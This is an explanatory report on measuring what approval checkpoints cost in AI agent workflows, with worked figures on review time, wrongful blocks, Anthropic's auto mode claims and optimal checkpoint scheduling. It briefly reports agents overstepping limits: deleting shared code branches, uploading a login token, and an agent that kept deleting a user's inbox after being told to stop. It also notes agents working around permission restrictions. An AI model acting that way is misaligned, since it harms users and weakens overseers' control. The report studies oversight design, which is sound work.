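# Measuring the usefulness cost of approval checkpoints in AI agent workflows

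## What an approval checkpoint is and what it is meant to buy

An approval checkpoint is a point at which an AI agent stops until a person approves, rejects or corrects its work. The person may be reviewing a single command, a plan or a finished piece of work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found some form of approval during the run in 15 of the 21 agent products it examined. A checkpoint is meant to prevent harm, but it also takes up someone's attention, delays the agent and sometimes stops good work.

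### Agents, tool calls and where the stop goes

A language model only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that fetch information (read an email) or change something (make a bank transfer). *Sapien* (2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents, describes the usual loop. A person types a task, such as making the transfer mentioned in an email to Alice. A control program called the harness sends the model the task and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run one particular tool with particular values. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete. For the transfer, the model might search the mailbox, open the message and then move the money, without anyone having specified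 those steps beforehand.

A checkpoint on a single action comes between the model's request to use a tool and the running of that tool. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, the system saves the requested call with all its values, sends a request to the approver and suspends that chain of work. If the approver agrees, the system reloads the saved call and runs exactly that one; if not, the agent receives the refusal and the approver's reason. The agent may work on other tasks while it waits. Saving the exact call matters because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes, the action a user approves can differ from the one the system then executes.

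An approval checkpoint makes an agent wait for permission, which an instruction to ask first cannot guarantee. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the model to read, and nothing enforced it. Watching an agent and interrupting it is not a checkpoint either, since the agent does not wait for the watcher. Experienced Claude Code users treat approval and interruption differently, letting more actions through automatically but also interrupting more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

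The thing a checkpoint should stop is a dangerous action, one that would cause serious harm or go beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's own incident log. An agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do such things:

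- it is overeager, and takes more initiative than the user would approve;
- it honestly mistakes what an action will affect, taking a shared resource for a test copy, say;
- someone has planted instructions in a file or web page that it reads, an attack known as prompt injection;
- the model is pursuing a goal of its own, which the company said in that article it did not then see in practice.

Anthropic attributed all three incidents to overeagerness, which is hard for a reviewer to spot because an overeager action looks like sensible problem-solving. A user who says "clean up old branches" may mean only the ones on their own machine, but the command that deletes everyone's looks the same whether or not the user wanted it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* makes the broader point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. Attaching a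 file to an email is harmless unless the agent filled that file with client records three steps earlier. Sorting single actions into dangerous and harmless is therefore a simplification, though nearly every measurement depends on it.

### Five arrangements

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how much it decides for itself). Limiting either one constrains the agent, and approval checkpoints limit autonomy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines low autonomy as pausing for approval at frequent checkpoints. Products differ considerably in how often and at what points their agents pause.

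The most cautious arrangement is for the agent to ask before every action, with a permission prompt for each one. In practice, agents can nearly always read without asking. Claude Code's Manual mode, for example, stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. Even so, Wang and colleagues estimate that one request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts. Manual mode was the normal starting point until August 2026, when Anthropic began moving new sessions to an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks proposed actions in place of a human approver.

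Another possibility is to ask only when the agent needs to leave a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can act freely but cannot reach what lies outside. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default in which Codex, the company's coding agent, reads, edits and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but needs permission to edit files elsewhere or use the network. This removes most of the questions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives as an illustration a snapshot of internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 would have interrupted the user. This approach depends on someone having drawn the boundary in the right place, since no prompt will protect the only copy of something valuable if it is inside the project folder.

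A person can also approve a plan. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025), writes out its intended steps in ordinary language, lets the user edit them, and does nothing until the user accepts. One decision then covers many actions, but only those that somebody foresaw. If the plan breaks down, Magentic-UI writes a new one and asks again. People seem to engage with plans more than with single prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, though they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

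Review can wait until the end, so that the agent works without stopping and a person inspects the result before accepting it. Anthropic mentions that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, leaves research agents running overnight and finds finished code changes ready for review in the morning. This requires one stop per task, and it works as long as any harm would come only from accepting the work, since a reviewer can't recall an email the agent sent overnight.

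Finally, people can make some decisions in advance by setting a standing rule for a whole class of actions, such as spending money or deleting files. The rule can allow those actions, forbid them, or require the agent to ask before each one. Only the first two decide anything in advance, since under an "ask" rule a person still has to decide each case.

Real products combine these. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that lets agents read anything and freely edit the user's project files. Writing elsewhere in the user's home directory always triggers an approval prompt, because such a write could change the agent's own permissions. Submitting a computation also always triggers one, even for users who have turned off confirmation of routine commands. Magentic-UI combines plan approval with a check on each action. Its developers mark every type of action as always,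 maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user about actions marked "always", such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with those marked "never", such as scrolling a page. For those marked "maybe", such as clicking a button, a second model decides whether to ask. Escalation means sending an action to a person instead of letting the system decide. If a system estimates risk as a number, the escalation threshold is the level above which it escalates.

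### Four outcomes of a review

Suppose a small company asks a coding agent to update its website with new prices, a new page and a faster picture gallery. The agent takes 200 actions. It takes 170 of them without asking, mostly reading files, editing pages in the project folder and running tests. It asks permission for the other 30, which are installing software packages, using the network, deleting things outside the folder and publishing the site. The agent therefore asks before 15% of its actions, which is roughly twice the rate in OpenAI's snapshot and far below the rate if it asked before every edit.

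Suppose 28 of the 30 proposed actions are harmless and two are dangerous. One would delete a folder of customers' uploads that the agent has mistaken for old test data. The other would publish the site with the payment system's password in a file anyone can open. The reviewer, either a person or a model, can approve or reject each action, and each action is either harmless or dangerous, so there are four possible outcomes.

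| | Reviewer allows it | Reviewer blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action | Miss | Catch |
| Harmless action | Correct approval | Wrongful block |

The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops, and the miss rate (often called the false-negative rate by engineers) is the share that gets through. The wrongful block rate (often called the false-positive rate) is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops. If the company's owner refuses the deletion, approves the publication, and turns down one harmless package because its name looks odd, the catch rate is 1 in 2, or 50%, and the wrongful block rate is 1 in 28, or about 3.6%.

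Neither rate means much without the other. An owner who refuses every action has a perfect catch rate, but the agent can't build the website. The two rates also have different denominators, which matters when dangerous actions are rare. If ten out of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a reviewer with a wrongful block rate of only 1% blocks about 100 good actions, ten times the number of dangerous ones.

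A published catch rate may describe either the reviewer or the whole arrangement, and the two can differ. Suppose that one of the 170 actions that ran without a question overwrote the only copy of the company's order records. The owner never saw that action, so the owner's catch rate is still 50%, but the whole arrangement stopped only one dangerous action in three.

Studies also differ in what they count as dangerous. Yan tested whether people stop "overreach", meaning any action outside the assigned task. One of the seven test cases was adding $12 of travel insurance to a booking. Anthropic tested people with a command that was meant to be clearly dangerous. Approving the insurance is a far smaller lapse than approving the command, so the two studies' catch rates should not be compared directly.

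### The cost and the harm prevented

The usefulness cost of a checkpoint is the value an agent would have delivered without it, minus the value it delivers with it, before counting any harm prevented. Write $V_0$ for the value of the work without the checkpoint and $V_1$ for the value with it, each after paying for the time people spend on supervision. Write $H_0$ and $H_1$ for the harm to expect in the two cases. Then

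$$\text{usefulness cost} = V_0 - V_1, \qquad \text{harm prevented} = H_0 - H_1,$$

$$\text{net value of the checkpoint} = (H_0 - H_1) - (V_0 - V_1).$$

The checkpoint is worth having when the last line is positive. Keeping the two brackets separate is useful because different things affect them. A faster interface lowers the usefulness cost but may not improve safety. A more attentive reviewer prevents more harm but probably takes longer.

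The first bracket can be negative, because a checkpoint sometimes makes the agent more useful. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a Surface laptop charger. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it and corrects the plan before anything has run. The correction prevents a wasted run or a wrong purchase rather than anything dangerous. Since an agent may work for minutes or hours, they offer the plausible hypothesis that resolving a misunderstanding at the planning stage is much easier than repairing the result. Such a gain should be counted as usefulness, and counting it as prevented harm too would count it twice.

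Software can easily count approval prompts, but the count measures neither the delay they cause nor the harm they prevent. If the website's owner is at the desk, approving a package may take a second. If the same prompt appears just after the owner has gone home, the agent may sit idle until morning. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* objects that nobody can start a large task and walk away when every file write and command needs approval. Prompts that the owner approves without reading prevent nothing, however many there are. People read less carefully as requests pile up, which is known as approval fatigue. It resembles habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus.

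In Yan's experiment, people who received 40% fewer approval prompts saved little time, if any, and had less protection. The experiment had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Some approved every action individually, while others first set standing rules for four kinds of consequence (a third group had an automated reviewer). The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. Intervention time, which is all the time a person spends supervising the agent, including setting up rules, averaged 142 seconds for people approving every action and 129 for those with rules. After statistical adjustment, the difference could have been anything from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. The people with rules also blocked 20 percentage points less overreach. Yan expects the time saved to grow over a day with more than 18 actions,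 since people set the rules only once.

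## How to measure what checkpoints cost

Yan timed how long people spent supervising an assistant, which is only part of what a checkpoint costs. The agent also stands idle until somebody answers, and the person who answers has to get back to whatever they were doing. Some work never gets finished, or never gets handed to the agent in the first place. The usefulness cost has six parts:

- review time, while the person reads the request and decides;
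- waiting time, while the agent does nothing because nobody has answered;
- resumption time, while the person gets back into the work that the request interrupted;
- wrongful blocks, after which the agent has to find another way or fails;
- abandoned tasks, when the person gives up on a job or never sees the request that is holding it up;
- tasks never delegated, when the person expects so many questions that they do the job by hand or leave it undone.

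Nearly every approval prompt involves review, waiting and resumption, all of which software can time. Lost work is harder to detect, but one overnight job that nobody dared to start may be a greater loss than the time spent on a week of prompts.

### Thirty prompts

Take the coding agent that asked permission 30 times while it updated a small company's website. Suppose the owner is doing other work and takes two minutes to notice each request, 20 seconds to review it and one minute to get back to work.

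| | Per prompt | 30 prompts | Whose time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the request | 2 min | 60 min | Agent |
| Reviewing it | 20 s | 10 min | Owner and agent |
| Resuming other work | 1 min | 30 min | Owner |

The owner loses 40 minutes and the agent finishes 70 minutes late. Adding these to get 110 minutes would count the ten minutes of review twice and treat a minute of idle software as equal to a minute of a person's day. The owner loses nothing during the hour in which requests sit unnoticed, because they are doing something else.

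The two figures can be combined once each has a price. Let $n$ be the number of prompts, and let $r$, $w$ and $s$ be the minutes spent reviewing, noticing and resuming. Let $p$ be the value of a minute of the person's time and $d$ the cost of finishing a minute later. Then

$$\text{time cost} = p\,n(r+s) + d\,n(w+r).$$

Review time now belongs in both terms, because it uses the owner's time and delays the job. If the owner's time is worth \$1 a minute and delay costs 10 cents a minute, the 30 prompts cost \$40 + \$7 = \$47. If customers see the wrong prices until the site is updated, and each minute of delay costs \$2, the same prompts cost \$40 + \$140 = \$180.

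The owner could cut the delay by watching the agent. Suppose the agent works for 90 minutes. An owner who watches notices every request at once and has no other work to resume, so the delay falls to ten minutes, but the job now takes up 100 minutes of the owner's time. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, though this tended to feel like wasted time, and eleven switched to other work. They found it hard to plan around a run that might end "within five seconds, or like an hour". One kept missing the end of runs even while watching for it.

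When a person runs several agents at once, a delay to one matters little as long as the others can carry on and nobody needs its result. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, usually has three or four sessions going, according to Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic. The scarce resource is Zhou's attention. Four agents with 30 requests each would take 160 minutes of a person's time if every request interrupted separately. Answering four waiting requests in one visit takes four reviews and one resumption, or 2 minutes 20 seconds instead of 5 minutes 20. The agents wait longer, but batching is still worthwhile until they are all waiting or a deadline is close.

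Giving an agent a second task while it waits for approval may lower its success rate. In *Switch-SWE* (2026), a test with 200 programming tasks, seven combinations of model and agent software solved fewer tasks when they had to switch between unfinished tasks in the same codebase. The average gap was 11.5%.

### How long it takes to resume work

The one minute allowed for resuming other work is the least certain number in the example. Most research on interruptions predates AI agents, and the times it reports range from half a second to half an hour, depending on what the researchers measured.

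The low estimates of how long people take to resume a task after an interruption come from laboratories, where psychologists measure how quickly they restart a brief, well-practised routine. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* reports roughly half a second of extra time, which depended on when the interruption came but not on how long it lasted. In a 2019 experiment, *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, people took 2.1 seconds to resume after short interruptions and 4.2 seconds after long ones.

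The long estimates of recovery time after an interruption come from research in offices. Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, followed 24 analysts, developers and managers for more than 700 hours. They resumed 77.2% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. When the interruption came from someone or something else, the average was 22 minutes and 37 seconds, which is probably the source of the popular claim that recovery takes 23 minutes. Both averages are elapsed times that overstate the time lost, because people worked on an average of 2.26 other things before they returned.

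Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computers of 27 people for two weeks and timed each stage of an interruption. After an alert, people took about five minutes on average to switch to their email. They then spent nine and a half minutes on email and whatever else they opened, and took roughly another 16 minutes to settle back into the original task. After 27% of alerts, they had not resumed the task within two hours. They returned sooner when its window had stayed visible. Much of the time lost to an alert therefore came from what people did after they had switched away, and a quick click on a permission prompt may not draw them into other activities in the same way.

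Programmers can be slow to restart even once they are back at their desks. *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (Parnin and Rugaber, 2009) analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers, treating a gap of 15 minutes or more as the end of a session. Programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of sessions, and took more than half an hour in about 30%. Parnin and Rugaber did not know why each programmer had stopped, and some of the delay was probably debugging that had to happen anyway.

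Timing tasks may also miss the harm of interruptions altogether. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, mostly German students, answer batches of emails with and without a "supervisor" who contacted them about every two minutes. Not counting time spent on the interruptions, people finished the interrupted batches about 10% faster, and wrote slightly shorter messages with no more errors. They also reported more frustration, effort and stress, with stress around 9 on a 20-point scale, against 7 without interruptions. They seem to have compensated by hurrying, and the experiment was too short to show whether anyone could keep that up all day.

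If resuming work takes four seconds, the 30 prompts use up 12 minutes of the owner's time in total. If it takes ten minutes, they use up more than five hours. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites earlier work that puts developers' recovery time at 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security tasks, but those figures can hardly apply to every prompt that someone approves at a glance. A company would do better to log how long its own staff take, after answering a prompt, to make their next edit in the window they had left.

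### Before, during and after a run

Checks cause much less waiting and resuming when the person chooses when they happen. This fits what users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps, wrote about it on Reddit. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, used a language model to label 73,093 first-person posts from late January to late April 2026 by what the writer cared about and whether the writer got it.

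Users were content with checks at the start or end of a run. One told the agent in advance which topics to turn down when arranging guest articles. Another let it prepare outreach messages freely under one rule, "nothing sends without a human". Users complained about permission requests in the middle of a run. One kept getting prompts to approve things they had already told the computer to do. Another ran the agent on a machine with no screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step.

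Checking before or after a run spared these users interruptions, but somebody still had to write the instructions and read the messages. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that such checking placed no burden on these users.

Across all the posts, writers who described the effort of supervising were mostly unhappy. They got what they valued in 29.4% of 1,914 such posts, compared with 76.1% of posts about time saved or spent. They did not object to approval itself, since posts about approval gates and other points of human intervention were favourable 67.7% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the whole collection.

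These percentages are shares of posts, and one prolific writer may account for many of those posts. The writers were early adopters with opinions they wanted to share, and the researchers checked the model's labels against human judgement on the same 400 posts they had used to develop the categories. The contrast between the edges and the middle of a run is based on a close reading of about 40 excerpts. It is a plausible account of what annoys people, but it doesn't measure how much time any arrangement takes.

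### Lost work

How much a refusal reduces an agent's usefulness depends on what the agent does next. It may find another route in seconds, spend an hour building a workaround or fail. Gusto, a business software company, found that about 10% of its Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026 included a refusal by the automated reviewer. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful and doesn't hold up legitimate tasks, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many refusals were mistaken or how much they disrupted the work.

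*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a measurement. It tested 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, under three levels of restriction. At the loosest level, the agent had administrator rights, an open network and a writable disk. The middle level removed the administrator rights. The strictest also limited the network to an approved list of sites and made most of the disk read-only.

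Under the strictest policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but by far the largest rise in cost. Seven tasks required something the policy forbade, so part of the loss was unavoidable. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents ran out of time or submitted wrong solutions, often after trying to get around the obstacle, and rarely gave up early. When the researchers ran two tasks 100 times under each of two conditions, the median cost roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agent was rebuilding tools or finding substitute data.

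*Permission Denied* compares task completion with and without permission restrictions, but it does not measure how much approval checkpoints reduce usefulness, because nobody was available to approve requests. Its results are closer to the effect of an approver who refuses every request to exceed the agent's permissions, whereas a real approver would let most harmless actions through after a delay. Davidovich and colleagues also list earlier tests of automatic controls, each at a single setting, which don't measure the effect of a human approver either. CaMeL, which enforces a fixed security policy, lost several points of task success and used 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Progent, which limits the tools an agent can call, largely kept its usefulness.

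A benchmark could measure how much checkpoints reduce an agent's usefulness by adding a condition in which the agent can ask for approval. A simulated approver would answer after a set delay and wrongly refuse a set share of harmless requests, and researchers could vary both. They would have to decide whether waiting counts toward a task's time limit. The tasks in *Permission Denied* have time limits, so if waiting counts, two minutes at each of 30 prompts could make a slow but otherwise successful agent fail.

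Tasks that nobody delegates won't appear in any benchmark. Zhou told Vorwerck that only Claude Code's automatic mode made Nuro's overnight runs possible. If his agents had stopped for permission, he presumably would not have started those jobs, and the logs would have contained no prompts or delays. Researchers could measure this loss by asking people to list the jobs they want done before telling them which checkpoint setting they will have. They could then follow every job on the list, including the ones that people do by hand.

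### What the usual metrics leave out

| Metric | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per session | How often the agent stops to ask | How long each stop lasts, and whether anyone reads the request |
| Intervention time | The person's time on supervision, including setting up rules | The agent's waiting, and usually the time needed to resume other work |
| Running time between interruptions | How long a person can leave the agent alone | Whether the agent achieves anything in that time |
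| Completion rate | The share of delegated tasks that get finished | Tasks nobody delegated, and harm along the way |
| Accepted output | Work that somebody judged good enough to use | The size of each piece, the time spent judging it and errors found later |

The completion rate can rise when checkpoints discourage people from delegating work. Suppose someone has ten jobs. With few checkpoints, they delegate all ten and the agent finishes eight, a rate of 80%. With many checkpoints, they delegate only the five easiest and the agent finishes all of them. The rate rises to 100%, though the agent finishes three fewer jobs. Dividing by the original ten jobs in both cases gives 80% with few checkpoints and 50% with many.

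The time an agent runs between interruptions is an ambiguous measure, because users also interrupt the agent themselves. According to Anthropic's data, as reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users interrupt in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. These interruptions may be a sign of good supervision rather than a loss of usefulness caused by the product.

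Accepted output is the measure closest to the value an agent delivers, as long as evaluators subtract the time spent reviewing it and the later rework. Measuring it per hour of human time, across all the jobs a person had, captures most of the usefulness lost to checkpoints. Evaluators also need to report the time from request to finished result, because output per hour would be the same if every job arrived a day late.

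### Plotting value against harm

None of these metrics measures the harm a checkpoint prevents, but a graph can show value and harm together. The horizontal axis shows expected harm per job, and the vertical axis shows delivered value minus the cost of people's time and delay. Each point represents the same kind of job run at a different checkpoint frequency. The best points are at the top left, where value is high and harm is low.

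Here is the website job again, with invented figures for harm. The finished site is worth \$500 and each prompt costs \$1.57, as in the \$47 example. For simplicity, we assume the owner never refuses a harmless action.

| Prompts | Delivered value | Expected harm | Value minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | \$500 | \$120 | \$380 |
| 5, for the riskiest actions | \$492 | \$60 | \$432 |
| 30 | \$453 | \$40 | \$413 |
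| 200, for every action | \$187 | \$50 | \$137 |

Asking about every action is worse than asking 30 times on both counts, because by then the owner has stopped reading the prompts. It is therefore a bad choice at any tolerance for risk. The other three points form a Pareto frontier, meaning that a gain on one axis requires a loss on the other. Choosing among them requires a judgement about harm. With these figures, five prompts is best, but if harm were three times as costly, 30 prompts would be better (\$333 against \$312).

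Davidovich and colleagues draw a similar graph of task success against the cost of running the agent. They did not measure how much harm their restrictions prevent, so their graph can show how a stricter policy affects task success and running cost, but not whether to adopt it.

Harm is harder to measure because serious incidents are rare. If one job in 200 goes badly wrong, there is a 61% chance that 100 test jobs will show no incident at all. Researchers can instead plant dangerous actions and measure the miss rate, which is the share that reviewers fail to catch. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one harmless prompt shown to each tester with a dangerous command. Expected harm per job is the miss rate multiplied by the number of dangerous actions in a real job and the average damage each one does. The last two numbers have to come from real use.

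### Anthropic's August 2026 figures

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated reviewer would become Claude Code's default and published two figures about usefulness. Vorwerck reports that, across all Claude Code usage, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted the automatic mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or proposed code changes).

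The nine-times figure comes mostly from removing prompts. If a change of settings makes an agent stop every 45 minutes instead of every five during a 90-minute job, the agent works nine times longer between stops but produces the same output. The gain is whatever usefulness was lost to the removed stops, which the ratio doesn't measure.

Vorwerck also doesn't give the underlying times or say whether nine is a ratio of averages or of medians. The difference could matter a good deal. If ten stretches of work last one minute each and one of them grows to 91 minutes, the average rises from one minute to ten but the median stays at one. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, quoted Anthropic's finding from earlier in 2026 that the median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds and had barely changed in months. People may also have chosen the automatic mode for their longest jobs, which would raise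 the figure even if the mode had no effect on any given job.

The 25% figure is about output, so it is closer to what matters, and its size is believable. If prompts took up a fifth of a developer's working time, removing them would allow 25% more work. In an eight-hour day, that is 96 minutes, or 72 prompts at the 80 seconds each assumed above. Anthropic describes users as facing dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day.

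But the announcement gives no baseline for the 25%, no period and no method of comparison. If the comparison is with people who kept manual approval, the two groups may have differed beforehand. The automatic mode was optional until 14 August, so the people or companies using it had chosen it. If those people already produced ten pull requests a week and everyone else eight, they would have shipped 25% more even if the mode had no effect. Latent Space also reports that new users automatically approved about 20% of the time and experienced ones more than 50%, so adopters were probably more practised with the tool.

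The 25% figure could also understate what someone who answers every prompt would gain, because the comparison group may include some of the many users who had already avoided most prompts by other means. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and that nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval.

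The number of pull requests is also an imperfect measure, because an agent can split one change into three, all of which colleagues have to read. The figure is consistent with a large benefit from removing prompts, but it doesn't prove there is one.

### Designs that would isolate the effect

The most direct remedy is for a company to randomly assign teams to manual approval or the automatic mode, then compare their accepted work after several weeks. It should assign whole teams because members review one another's code, so one person's extra pull requests take up a colleague's time. It should also count everyone in their assigned group, even those who change the setting back. Dropping them would recreate the original problem by leaving only the people who liked the new mode.

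With few participants, it is more efficient to have each person work under every condition. Mark and colleagues did this in 2008, using every possible order of their three conditions so that practice would not favour any of them. Pu and colleagues had 16 people work with and without a side chat designed for the minutes spent waiting for an agent. With the chat, participants switched away from their task less but reported a higher mental workload. If each person had tried only one version, differences between people might have hidden that increase in workload. The drawback of this design is that habits carry over. Someone who has spent a week clicking "approve" without reading may not start reading in the second week.

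Anthropic explains in its research on agent autonomy that it can link a user's requests across sessions, so it could also compare the same users before and after they switched to the automatic mode. That would remove lasting differences between people. The measured effect of the automatic mode would still include the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, such as the release of a better model.

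Companies that don't want to force a setting on anyone can randomise a nudge. Claude Code may show users who have chosen a different default a one-time prompt asking whether they want to switch. Anthropic could show it to a random half of them first. Suppose 60% of those who see the prompt end up in the automatic mode, against 20% of those who don't, and the whole group that saw it produces 4% more accepted work. The prompt moved 40% of people, so the gain among those it moved is

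$$\frac{4\%}{0.60-0.20} = 10\%.$$

This works only if the prompt affects output solely by getting people to switch, and if it discourages nobody from switching. The 10% applies only to people a prompt can persuade. It would be weak evidence about the effect on enthusiasts who switched months earlier, or on people who would refuse anyway.

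## Where to place checkpoints in a long task

If an agent takes 30 steps and a person checks only the finished result, a mistake in step 2 may spoil the 28 steps that follow. Checking after every step prevents that, but it could take the person as much work as doing the task themselves. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for choosing which steps to check. The method minimises the expected time until the task is finished correctly, so it covers only part of the usefulness cost and does not account for harm.

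### How people find and fix an agent's mistakes

The method is based on observations of eight people supervising three existing agents (Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use). Each person oversaw five tasks, such as booking a hotel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking game Overcooked. In all but the first task they checked only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked that. Checking everything did not appeal either, with one person saying that in that case "I'd rather do it myself".

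When a result was wrong, most people went through the same four stages: confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. One agent, for example, recorded that it had clicked on 4 July when the screen showed 9 July. A user in that position would:

- confirm, by comparing the finished booking with the request, and see that the dates are wrong;
- diagnose, by going back to the beginning and inspecting each step until they reach the bad click;
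- correct, by telling the agent which date to choose;
- wait while the agent redoes that step and everything after it.

A checkpoint partway through a task adds a confirmation but shortens the second and fourth stages. The user inspects only the steps since the last checkpoint, and the agent repeats only the steps up to the current one.

### The recurrence

Suppose a task has $N$ steps and the user has just confirmed that everything up to step $i$ is right. The agent will now work alone until step $j$ and then stop. Write $T(i,j)$ for the expected time from here to a correct result, and $V(i)$ for the smallest value of $T(i,j)$ over all possible choices of $j$. Once the user has confirmed the last step there is nothing left to do, so $V(N)=0$. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

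$$T(i,j)=c_j+P_{ij}\,V(j)+\sum_{m=i+1}^{j}F_{im}\left[\sum_{k=i+1}^{m}d_k+a_m+\sum_{k=m}^{j}r_k+V(m-1)\right].$$

- $c_j$ is the time the user needs to confirm the state after step $j$.
- $P_{ij}$ is the chance that every step from $i+1$ to $j$ succeeds, which is the product of their success rates $p_{i+1}\cdots p_j$. If they all succeed, the remaining time is $V(j)$.
- $F_{im}$ is the chance that step $m$ is the first to go wrong, or $p_{i+1}\cdots p_{m-1}(1-p_m)$.
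- The bracket is the cost of that mistake. The user spends $d_k$ inspecting each step up to $m$ and $a_m$ explaining the correction. The agent spends $r_k$ redoing each step from $m$ to $j$. The task then continues from step $m-1$, the last one known to be right.

The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the steps because that run takes the same time under every schedule. Each mistake needs one correction no matter when the user finds it, so the correction time $a_m$ raises the total without changing which schedule is best.

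The formula for an early step depends on the values for later ones, so Zhou and colleagues solve it backwards. The only possible next checkpoint from step $N-1$ is the end, which gives $V(N-1)$. There are two choices from step $N-2$, and the computer keeps the one that gives the lower $V(N-2)$. It continues back to the start, storing the best next checkpoint for every position. This technique, called dynamic programming, avoids checking every possible combination of checkpoints.

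### A two-step task by hand

We assume that each confirmation, inspection and redone step takes one unit of time, and we leave out correction. Each of the two steps succeeds with probability $p$, and the user keeps the same policy after an error.

Start with the last step. Let $L$ be the expected time once the user has confirmed step 1. They always make one confirmation. If step 2 is wrong, they also spend one unit on inspection and one on redoing it, and are then back where they started:

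$$L=1+(1-p)(1+1+L)\quad\Rightarrow\quad L=\frac{3-2p}{p}.$$

Now let $S$ be the expected time when the user checks after each step. If step 1 is right, $L$ remains. If it is wrong, the user inspects it, the agent redoes it, and they begin again:

$$S=1+pL+(1-p)(2+S)\quad\Rightarrow\quad S=\frac{6-4p}{p}.$$

Let $E$ be the expected time when the user checks only at the end. If step 1 was wrong, the user inspects one step but the agent redoes both. If step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, the user inspects two and the agent redoes one:

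$$E=1+(1-p)(3+E)+p(1-p)(3+L)\quad\Rightarrow\quad E=\frac{7-5p-p^2}{p}.$$

At 90% success per step, checking only at the end takes $1.69/0.9=1.88$ units, against $2.4/0.9=2.67$ for checking each step. The extra confirmation takes a full unit and usually finds no mistake. At 50%, checking each step takes fewer units, $4/0.5=8$ against $4.25/0.5=8.5$, because half the time the agent would otherwise build step 2 on a mistake. The two policies take the same number of units when $p^2+p=1$, or at about 62% success per step.

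With more steps, the best schedule often falls between checking every step and checking only at the end. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps that succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time, where everything again costs one unit. The solution to the recurrence has checkpoints after steps 2 and 5, for an expected cost of 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. If the first check shows that step 2 was wrong, the next checkpoint moves to after step 3.

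### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedules with checking only at the end. They recruited 48 participants from a university to supervise a simulated agent, which showed a "working" screen and then pre-made screenshots, so that its speed and mistakes were the same for everyone. The mistakes were copied from real ones, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item. Each participant did a shopping task, an image-editing task and an Overcooked task under both schedules. The two versions of each task had different content, but the error was in the same position.

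| Task | Steps | Success per step | End check only | With checkpoints | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 272.93 s | 225.33 s | 17.44% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 233.26 s | 215.85 s | 7.46% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 313.54 s | 264.51 s | 15.64% |
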